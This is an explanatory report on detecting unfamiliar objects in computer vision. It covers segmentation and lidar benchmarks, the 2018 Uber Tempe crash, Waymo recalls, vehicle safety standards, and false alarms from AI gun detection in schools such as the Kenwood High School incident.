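Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, propose a detector that labels each object as harmful or harmless instead of naming it. An object is harmful if it lies in a danger zone ahead of the vehicle. The zone's length in metres is twice the speed in metres per second, plus a minimum safe distance, and the zone bends with the steering angle. The detector doesn't have to decide whether a mattress is more like a car or a cyclist, but it still has to find the mattress after training only on known kinds of object. The labels also depend on position alone, so an empty plastic bag in the zone counts as harmful. The researchers built their training and test data in a driving simulator.

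### Scoring every pixel

Semantic segmentation gives a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. The classes usually include road, buildings, vegetation and sky as well as road users, so nearly every ordinary pixel should match one of them. Low scores for every class are therefore unusual, as they are in a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues point out that segmentation always gives an unknown object some score, while a box detector can leave it out entirely.

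Nayal and colleagues applied this idea in 2023 with a method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", which marks a region as unknown if it scores low for every known class. Suppose a network has separate scores for road, car and building. A pixel in the middle of a car scores 0.02, 0.95 and 0.01, which add up to 0.98. A pixel on a mattress scores 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.35, so the system marks it as unknown. A pixel on the edge between the car and the road might score 0.50, 0.48 and 0.01, which add up to 0.99, so it still counts as known, as with the object that could be a van or a car.

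In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) instead scored each pixel by its highest logit. They compared this score with several others on StreetHazards, a simulated city with unusual objects in its streets, and on BDD-Anomaly, a set of real driving scenes. They measured false alarms as the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones. This reverses the roles of known and unknown images in the usual FPR95.

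| Score for each pixel | StreetHazards: false alarms | StreetHazards: AUROC | BDD-Anomaly: false alarms | BDD-Anomaly: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 26.5% | 0.89 | 14.0% | 0.93 |
| Top softmax score | 33.7% | 0.88 | 24.5% | 0.88 |
| "Background" class | 69.0% | 0.59 | 40.1% | 0.70 |

The highest logit worked best in both tests. Part of its advantage probably comes from the edges between objects, where softmax scores cause many false alarms. If an edge pixel has logits of 6 for both road and car, its top softmax score is only about 0.5, but its highest logit is still 6. Across the edge from road to car, the car logit rises while the road logit falls, so the higher of the two can stay about the same.

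The "background" class did badly even though it was meant to contain everything outside the other classes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it may not correspond to visually rare things. This fits the experience with detectors, where a class trained on ordinary clutter may not respond to a strange object on the road.

Even the best of these scores would be difficult to use in a vehicle. A false-alarm rate of 14% means 140,000 wrongly flagged pixels in an ordinary million-pixel image. Anomalous pixels are also rare, so only about 11% of the pixels flagged by the highest logit in StreetHazards, and 5% in BDD-Anomaly, were anomalous, averaged over a range of thresholds. A developer could ignore small scattered patches, but might then miss distant obstacles, which cover few pixels.

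These segmentation networks had softmax outputs, so the results show that the overall level of the logits is useful, but they do not test sigmoid training. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whole-image classifiers trained with sigmoid outputs to recognise several objects in one photograph. With PASCAL-VOC as the known images, catching 95% of the unfamiliar images meant also flagging 36% of the known ones using the highest logit, and 82% using softmax on the same logits. On COCO, another collection of everyday scenes, the figures were 40% and 82%. The highest logit therefore worked better for photographs with several correct labels, where softmax makes the objects share the score.

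### Results on the road-anomaly benchmarks

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan are two of the main public tests for detecting unknown objects in street scenes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fishyscapes mixes real and synthetic images, while SegmentMeIfYouCan uses real ones. Both originally scored individual pixels. A newer benchmark, OoDIS, uses images from both but scores whole objects, which is closer to what a vehicle needs. To do well on OoDIS, a method has to find each obstacle separately and outline it or draw a box around it.

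Ilyas and colleagues report the following average precision for bounding boxes on OoDIS, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well a box must fit the object.

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynOE-OD, best network for each set | 57.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |
| SynOE-OD, smallest image-only network | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| Detector guided by text prompts | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
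| UGainS, based on pixel uncertainty | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |

SynOE-OD had the best published results on all three sets when the paper appeared in 2026. On RoadObstacle, the smallest version barely beat the text-guided detector, so much of the lead there depends on the choice of network. The RoadObstacle score rises to 87.5 if a box needs to overlap the object by only 50%, which is probably enough for a vehicle to avoid it.

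RoadAnomaly remains much harder. Its pictures come from the web, not from vehicle cameras. Some show dense groups, such as a flock of sheep, while SynOE-OD's training pictures had at most three painted objects each. UGainS did poorly on every dataset, which suggests that per-pixel scores are not enough to separate neighboring objects or place their boxes accurately.

### Unknown objects in lidar data

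A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. It can record a mattress as a solid shape even if no detector recognises it. But the points are sparse and show only the sides that face the sensor. Li, Kang and colleagues give this as one reason why known and unknown objects are harder to separate in lidar data.

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for unknown objects to an existing lidar detector, CenterPoint, without changing the detector itself. CenterPoint first finds the objects and draws a box around each. A small added network then converts each object's features, and the size and position of its box, into a vector that can be compared with CLIP's vector for a sentence such as "This object is a car". During training, the network learns to bring each known object's vector close to the vector for its class sentence.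 In use, the system calculates the similarity between the object's vector and the vector for each class sentence, then multiplies the highest similarity by the length of the object's vector. If the result is below a threshold, the object counts as unknown.

This is an all-low rule that uses similarities instead of sigmoid scores. Kösel and colleagues found that the highest similarity alone did not separate known from unknown objects well enough. The length helped because it tended to differ between the two groups, as in the earlier experiments with feature vectors.

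They tested the method on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, treating nine kinds of object as unknown. One version of CenterPoint divides the point cloud into small cubes and the other into vertical columns.

| Score | FPR95, cubes | AUROC, cubes | FPR95, columns | AUROC, columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own score | 63.0% | 0.85 | 70.5% | 0.85 |
| Highest logit | 55.9% | 0.86 | 66.9% | 0.86 |
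| Top softmax score | 44.6% | 0.89 | 46.0% | 0.90 |
| Energy score | 73.8% | 0.82 | 89.2% | 0.79 |
| Training on resized objects | 37.0% | 0.89 | 66.7% | 0.84 |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 0.90 | 38.8% | 0.91 |

ALOOD performed about equally well with both versions. The method in the row above it, which trains on known objects stretched or shrunk to unusual sizes, had a slightly better FPR95 with one version and a far worse one with the other. As with YOLOv10, softmax beat the highest logit on objects that a detector had already selected. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the highest logit was better on whole images and pixels, so the best score depends on the stage at which the system applies it.

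At a threshold that keeps 95% of the known objects, ALOOD, the method from Kösel and colleagues, still accepts more than a third of the unknown ones. The test covers only objects that CenterPoint detects, so an obstacle it misses never receives a score. The researchers trained only on scenes that contained none of the nine unknown kinds of object, so the detector never learned to treat them as background. If a manufacturer trained on ordinary recordings, with such objects left in but unlabelled, its detector might miss more of them, and ALOOD could not check those.

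## What a vehicle does with an object it cannot name

A classifier is finished with an image once it abstains, but a vehicle keeps moving. At 45 mph, it travels another 20 metres in the next second, following whatever plan it already has. If that plan doesn't account for the unnamed object, abstaining has the same effect as deciding that the road is clear.

### From class scores to the brakes

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes in detail the driving system of an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to the report, the system worked roughly as follows.

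1. Lidar, radar and cameras detected objects around the vehicle.
2. The software tracked each object from one moment to the next and calculated its heading and speed.
3. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.
4. It gave the object a likely goal based on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The software then combined this goal with the object's past positions to predict several possible paths.
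5. If a predicted path crossed the vehicle's own, the software changed the vehicle's route or speed, or began an emergency procedure.

An abstention can get lost at any of these steps. A detector that treats an unfamiliar object as background drops it at the start. Tracking can delay the response, because trackers commonly ignore an object until it has been detected in several consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres in that time.

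If the system keeps the object as an "unknown obstacle", it still has to predict the object's movement. Uber's software gave "other" objects no goal and assumed that they would stay where they were. It considered such an object a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the vehicle's path. This is reasonable for a mattress, but not for a person whom the classifier has failed to recognise.

The planner also needs an estimate of how bad a collision would be. Taha and colleagues give the example of a heavy metal object that a vehicle misclassifies as rubbish and drives into. If the classifier abstains, the planner has no class from which to estimate the damage, so the developers have to choose a default. Treating every unknown object as solid is cautious, but it makes the vehicle brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

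### The Uber crash of March 2018

The crash happened at night on a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV with one operator in the driver's seat, approached at about 45 mph. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software recorded.

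| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
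| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it happened. But each time her class changed, Uber's software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. If a person 6 metres to the side of a vehicle's path walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second, a program can calculate from a second of past positions that the person will reach the path in four seconds. It can't calculate a speed from the latest position alone, and when Uber's software had only that, it treated the woman as stationary.

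When a class lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, the goal assigned to that class led to a wrong prediction. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane, so the software predicted that the woman would move along the left lane, parallel to the SUV, when she was walking across the lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as a stationary unknown object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the SUV's lane to steer around, and the software detected an emergency. It then held back its braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard and for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software sounded an alert and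 planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

The incorrect prediction 3.9 seconds before impact mattered more than the one-second delay. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Even if it had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, it could have slowed the SUV by only about 8 mph within these limits. At 3.9 seconds, the SUV was 74 metres away, and stopping within the same limits takes about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the computer or the brakes. A correct prediction then would have left enough room for a controlled stop.

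### What the crash shows about class scores

The NTSB report gives no class scores or thresholds and does not describe the classifier's output layer, so it isn't evidence for or against sigmoid outputs. Radar and lidar produced the recorded classes, and the woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact. A better image classifier might have had little usable input until then.

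The crash is better evidence about what happens after a system abstains. The software could label an object "other" and did so repeatedly, but that label led it to treat a moving person as stationary. A system using a sigmoid classifier with a perfect threshold would have failed in the same way if it had treated objects labeled "none of the classes" as stationary.

It isn't clear why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. One passage of the report says this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Another says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road.

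The NTSB concluded that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for most of the six seconds before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety procedures, including its decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

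After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. It also let the braking build up four times as fast. If maximum braking stayed at 7 m/s², the vehicle could have slowed by about 16 mph in the last 1.2 seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version of the software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Because the simulation combined all the changes, it doesn't show how much each one helped.

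### Noticing an object without naming it

A vehicle can respond to an obstacle it cannot classify if it can detect that something solid is there and measure how it is moving. Developers have several ways of getting this information, and each fails in different cases.

Lidar clustering removes the points on the road surface, then groups the remaining points that are close together and treats each group as an object. A mattress standing on its edge forms a clear group, but one lying flat is harder to detect at a distance. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are 70 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so all of them may miss an object 25 centimetres high. Clustering can also merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside them, or turn spray and exhaust fumes into obstacles. Li and colleagues, in their review of three-dimensional data, add that point density varies and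 that the same object can look very different from another viewpoint.

An occupancy grid divides the area around the vehicle into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. If p is the probability suggested by a new sensor reading alone, and the cell started at 0.5, the program updates a running total L for the cell:

$$L_{new} = L_{old} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

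A sigmoid function turns the total, L, back into a probability. Three readings that each suggest a probability of 0.7 raise L from 0 to 2.54 and the probability to 0.93. The formula assumes that the readings make independent errors. If a reflection from a wet road causes all three, the grid assigns a high probability to an obstacle that doesn't exist. Moving objects are also a problem, because a cell that a cyclist has just left may still count as occupied, and the grid alone doesn't show where the cyclist is going. A flat grid can also wrongly mark an overhanging branch as an obstacle on the road.

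Free-space estimation looks for safe road instead of objects. The software marks the surface that the vehicle can safely drive on and treats everything else as blocked. An obstacle therefore needs no class, but the software must recognise safe road. Shadows and fresh tarmac can cause false alarms, while floodwater can look like smooth road. A chain across an entrance hides very little of the surface behind it, so most of the image still shows open road. If a neural network does the marking, it can also make mistakes on unfamiliar images, as a classifier can.

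Developers can train a detector with an "unknown" class, as Ilyas and colleagues did with painted objects. This gives the tracker a box to follow, but the detector still misses objects too different from its training examples. The tracker also can't infer how an object will move from the "unknown" label, so it has to estimate movement from past positions and keep those positions when the label changes from "unknown" to "bicycle".

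These methods complement each other because lidar doesn't depend on how an object looks in a photograph, and a camera can show objects that fall between laser beams. But their errors are not fully independent, since conditions such as heavy rain can impair both sensors.

### Robotaxi recalls

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. When it recalls its software, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. These reports describe failures in vehicles that carry the public, but contain few technical details and no class scores.

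On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Waymo then recalled its entire fleet of 672 vehicles, according to WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self driving vehicles for software map updates* (2024). NHTSA (2024) summarised the defect as a possible failure to avoid "a pole or similar object".

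According to The Robot Report, the software had assigned the pole "a low damage score", and the map lacked the hard edge of the road in the alley. This suggests that the vehicle detected the pole but underestimated the damage from hitting it. If a planner assigns a penalty of 1 to touching an object and 5 to stopping short of its destination, it will drive into the object however accurate the classifier is. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a commentary on the recall, supposes that the vehicle could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the problem came from pulling over where the map wrongly showed a safe area. It also asks how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

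A larger group of collisions involved gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more with similar barriers during the investigation. Nobody was injured. The report attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, but leaves the field for the cause blank, so some vehicles may have missed a barrier completely and others may have detected it and responded badly. Waymo says a software update, which reached the whole fleet by late December 2024, made such collisions much less likely.

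On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be impassable but only slowed down before driving on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary remedy, Waymo stopped its vehicles from driving when and where fast roads had a higher risk of flooding. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the company later suspended its service in six cities after videos showed two Waymo vehicles stopping in floodwater in Atlanta.

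Waymo vehicles also drove into closed sections of freeway. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Cones and signs are familiar objects, but a vehicle may recognise each one and still fail to detect that the lane is closed.

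The software remedy for the freeway cases makes a vehicle act on doubt by slowing down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. Waymo's remote staff can also give more help if a vehicle enters one. The remedy evidently didn't solve every problem with closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but the earlier freeway recall had the same number, so someone may have confused the two. Days before the November recalls, California's motor vehicle department had barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways.

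The Dallas Observer describes a federal investigation of Avride, whose vehicles had 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin over about five months. In some of them, the vehicles hit stationary objects, even though a human driver was monitoring the system in every case.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A cautious developer could make the vehicle brake whenever the classifier abstains, but the classifier makes so many decisions that even a low rejection rate would cause frequent braking. A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. With one decision per frame, a threshold that rejects 5% of known scenes, the setting used to calculate FPR95, would reject 1,800 frames an hour, or one every two seconds. A threshold that rejects only 0.1% would still produce 36 rejections an hour, or 180 if the classifier judges five objects in each frame.

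A single rejected frame is not necessarily dangerous. If the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it loses about 1.6 mph, and a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react gets about 1 metre closer before reacting. If the braking lasts a full second, the vehicle loses 16 mph and the following driver gets 7 metres closer before reacting, which is enough for a collision if the cars were 5 metres apart.

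Rear-end collisions are already common for automated test vehicles. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's vehicles in automated mode over the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The report doesn't show how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the vehicle respond only after several rejected frames in a row. If 5% of frames were rejected independently, the probability that three given frames would all be rejected would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The real probability for consecutive frames is likely higher because they show nearly the same scene in the same light from nearly the same angle, so a reflection that confuses the classifier in one frame will probably confuse it in the next.

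The table compares independent errors with an invented case in which each rejected frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. In both columns, the threshold rejects 5% of known frames. An episode is an unbroken run of rejected frames.

| Per hour | Independent errors | 90% chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected frames | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Separate episodes | 1,710 | 180 |
| Episodes of at least 3 frames | 4 | 146 |
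| Episodes of at least 10 frames | Almost none | 70 |

Waiting for three frames removes nearly all false alarms if the errors are independent, but fewer than a fifth of the episodes if the errors repeat. Even waiting for ten frames leaves 70 false alarms an hour, and the tenth frame arrives 0.9 seconds after the first, by which time a vehicle at 45 mph has travelled 18 metres. Uber's one-second delay was a similar attempt to reduce false alarms by waiting.

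Smoothing also can't correct an error present in every frame. In Tempe, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a vote among its recent classifications could not have produced the right one. Smoothing her positions across the changes of class would have been more useful, because her movement was evidence of a hazard however the software classified her.

A vehicle can also match its response to how uncertain the classification is. Under Chow's rule, the confidence threshold can be higher when abstaining does less harm. Easing off the accelerator does little harm and is easy to reverse, so a vehicle can do it for an uncertain object and brake hard only if lidar also shows something solid. Slowing down gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. But it isn't enough if the vehicle then continues into the hazard, as on the flooded road, so the software also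 needs a rule for when to stop if the uncertainty remains.

### What the safety standards ask

Two international standards deal with this kind of failure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells the full texts but describes their general approach in public summaries.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It applies, for example, when the camera works but the classifier mistakes a mattress for open road. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken camera.

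The standard classifies driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to test the known hazardous situations and reduce their risk. They also have to search for unknown hazardous situations and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Nobody can list every unknown object, so developers have to argue this from evidence such as varied road tests, simulations and reports from vehicles already in use. A record of the classifier's abstentions could help them find unfamiliar scenes, but it would not include unfamiliar objects that scored high for a known class.

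ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies specifically to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers the risk that an AI component's output is inadequate even when its hardware and software have no fault. It also covers training data, testing and the safety argument, and has a chapter on measures during operation, which is where runtime monitoring belongs. An abstention rule could be one such measure, provided the developers can show what the vehicle does after the classifier abstains.

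The public summaries of both standards set no threshold or acceptable false-alarm rate, and they don't require sigmoid outputs or any other method of detecting unfamiliar objects. Developers have to choose these themselves and justify them for the vehicle's intended roads and speeds. Uber's experience after the Tempe crash illustrates why speed matters. The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second braking delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

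## Security cameras, gun detection and face search

Gun detection is a simpler task for a camera system than driving. The system searches for one or a few kinds of object, and nearly everything it records is irrelevant, such as students, bags and empty corridors. When the scores are low, it raises no alarm and nobody has to act. A school can ignore an unfamiliar object as long as it isn't a weapon, whereas a vehicle needs a plan for objects it can't identify.

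When "gun" is the only class, giving low scores to phones, umbrellas and snack bags matters far more than the choice between softmax and sigmoid, which makes little difference. Some of these objects will score high because they share features with guns, such as a dark shape in a raised hand.

A low score can also mean that the camera has no clear view. A dirty lens, a badly placed camera and an empty corridor all result in no alarm, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that a building is safe.

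Vendors rarely publish details of their output layers. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes systems that label each object in a video frame, such as a dog, a person or a possible gun, so some detectors may have several classes. The incidents below show what happens when a harmless object scores high or a camera misses a gun, but they are not evidence for or against sigmoid outputs.

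### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland began using gun-detection software from Omnilert in 2023. According to Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023), the plan covered 7,000 cameras and was the largest of its kind in the country. The software checks camera images for guns, and Omnilert's staff review possible detections before sending an alert to the district. District safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it.

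On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

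| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the district an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

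At least six police cars arrived, according to the complaint summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). Eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon.

Omnilert's reviewers had forwarded the image. In The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who was shown the image by police, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge which description is right.

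### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its findings in November 2025. According to The Banner, the investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. He was holding something near his hip that extended slightly beyond his fingers. This is a plausible example of shared features, because a hand holding a small gun can look much the same.

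The investigators also explained why police could still come after an alert was cancelled. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. On a phone, this could hide the cancellation message. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer instead accuses her of overriding the cancellation.

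Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. District officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training, but there were no attendance records to confirm it. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing the text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same format, and training school executives and police twice a year.

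The Banner reports that the investigation found no racial bias in the software, with the explanation that it looks at moving objects and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. A detector that never receives race as an input can still have unequal error rates. It could, for example, make more mistakes with dark objects against dark skin or in poorly lit places. To test this, investigators would need to compare false alarms per hour of footage for different groups of students.

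### How rare guns turn small error rates into daily alarms

Suppose software checks each of 7,000 cameras once a second, which makes about 605 million checks a day. A false-alarm rate of one in 100 million checks would produce about six false alarms a day, or about 2,200 a year. If a gun appears in view of a working camera once a year and the software detects it, about one alarm in 2,200 is real.

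The once-a-second rate is an assumption, and the number of cameras is uncertain. The inspector general counted 9,500, which would raise the total to eight false alarms a day. The students' lawyer claims the district gets 12 false alarms a day. Nobody has verified this figure, but with 7,000 cameras it would mean one false alarm in 50 million checks.

Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports inspector general's statistics showing that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. As a rough estimate, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 therefore led to a justified call to the police. Twelve forwarded alerts a day would make about 8,800 over the two years, which fits The Banner's description of "thousands". If those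 12 are the 4% that survived the first review, the software was flagging about 300 objects a day.

The lawsuit cites the same investigation for its claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this claim overstates the evidence, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Software that flags a realistic toy gun is working as its developers intended, even though the alert may not require a police response.

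Another figure from the complaint is easy to misread. The software reportedly gave Allen's image a score of 90%, which sounds like nine chances in ten that he had a gun. Whether it means that depends on how common guns were in the training data. If half the training images contained a gun, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 shows only that such an image is nine times as common among gun images as among harmless ones. If one check in 100 million shows a real gun, the probability for that image is

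$$\frac{9 \times 10^{-8}}{1 + 9 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 0.00000009$$

or about nine in 100 million. Omnilert's training mix isn't public, so this is not an estimate for Allen's image. It does show why a reviewer who sees "90%" beside a picture may trust it far too much.

### What a higher threshold costs

The district could ask for a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, but the software would then miss more guns. The table gives an invented example in which the logits for harmless images and for visible guns follow bell curves of equal width, with centres seven standard deviations apart.

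| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms a day | Visible guns missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 605 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 60 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 6 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.6 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.06 | 26% |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms means missing more guns. The detector in this example also has an extraordinarily high AUROC of 0.9999996. An AUROC of 0.95 would be a strong result in most of the experiments on unfamiliar images, but the two centres would then be only 2.3 standard deviations apart, and at six false alarms a day the detector would miss 99.95% of guns.

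A real detector's errors won't follow a bell curve this far from the centre, and each second of footage isn't an independent test. If a gun stays in view for ten seconds, the software has ten chances to detect it, though a poor camera angle may spoil all of them. The software also has ten chances to mistake an odd-looking umbrella for a gun. Even so, laboratory figures such as FPR95 are far too coarse for this task. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless images would produce about 605,000 alarms a day on these cameras.

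Omnilert defends sending anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers because, as it told WMAR-2 News, "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome." If missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a gun exceeds about one in 1,000. However, a threshold that low makes sense only if false alarms do little harm. That is true when a reviewer presses "cancel", but at Kenwood a false alarm ended with officers pointing guns at teenagers. The right threshold therefore depends on how reliably people stop the software's false alarms.

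Baltimore City's schools, a separate district, tolerate far more false alarms because each one leads to a milder response, a bag search. They use Evolv walk-through scanners at 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, students pass through the scanners 14,000 times each morning and about 30% of entries trigger an alert, or about 4,200 alerts a day. Nearly all come from items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in part of the next. A bag search is an annoyance, but the person doing it has the student in front of them, while a camera alert may reach an officer who has never seen the student and has only a report of a gun.

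### What human review adds

The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) states that a human must verify every alert, because none of the systems it covers is completely accurate. Four of the state's 24 school districts were using AI to analyse video, and six were considering it. Districts described staffing as the largest running cost of weapon detection, and often a prohibitive one. They pay extra to have the vendor's staff verify alerts.

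Human review clearly removes many errors, judging by the 96% figure for Omnilert's monitoring. But reviewers are more likely to err on images that the software also gets wrong. A reviewer who mistakes only one ordinary object in 1,000 for a gun will do much worse on the objects the software flags, because it flags objects that look like guns.

Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "code red" lockdown over a student carrying a clarinet. The school uses software from ZeroEyes, whose analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before alerting the school or the police. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests the student may have held the clarinet like a gun. If so, the pose could have misled the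 analyst as well as the software.

ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. To assess false alarms, it would be more useful to know which harmless objects the software was trained on and how often it still flags them. Jacobs found that the company has released little data on the software's accuracy or false alarms. The school district pays $250,000 for the service but would not say whether it has ever stopped a real threat.

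Time also limits what reviewers can do. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff misjudged the image and passed it on within seconds, while the district's staff took a minute or two and judged it correctly. One case can't show that the extra time made the difference, but a short video and a second look should help someone tell a snack bag from a gun. But a school facing a real attack may not have a minute. ZeroEyes reportedly takes less than five seconds to go from capturing an image to sending officers, which leaves an analyst almost no time to look for context.

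The last failure at Kenwood was that the police response went ahead after reviewers had correctly decided there was no gun. Similarly, in the Uber crash, the software's "other" label didn't lead to a cautious response. Sending every alert to many people makes a failure like Kenwood's more likely. If each of 15 recipients independently has a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation, the chance that at least one overlooks it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. Most people who overlooked it would do nothing further, but a call from one of them would be enough to bring the police.

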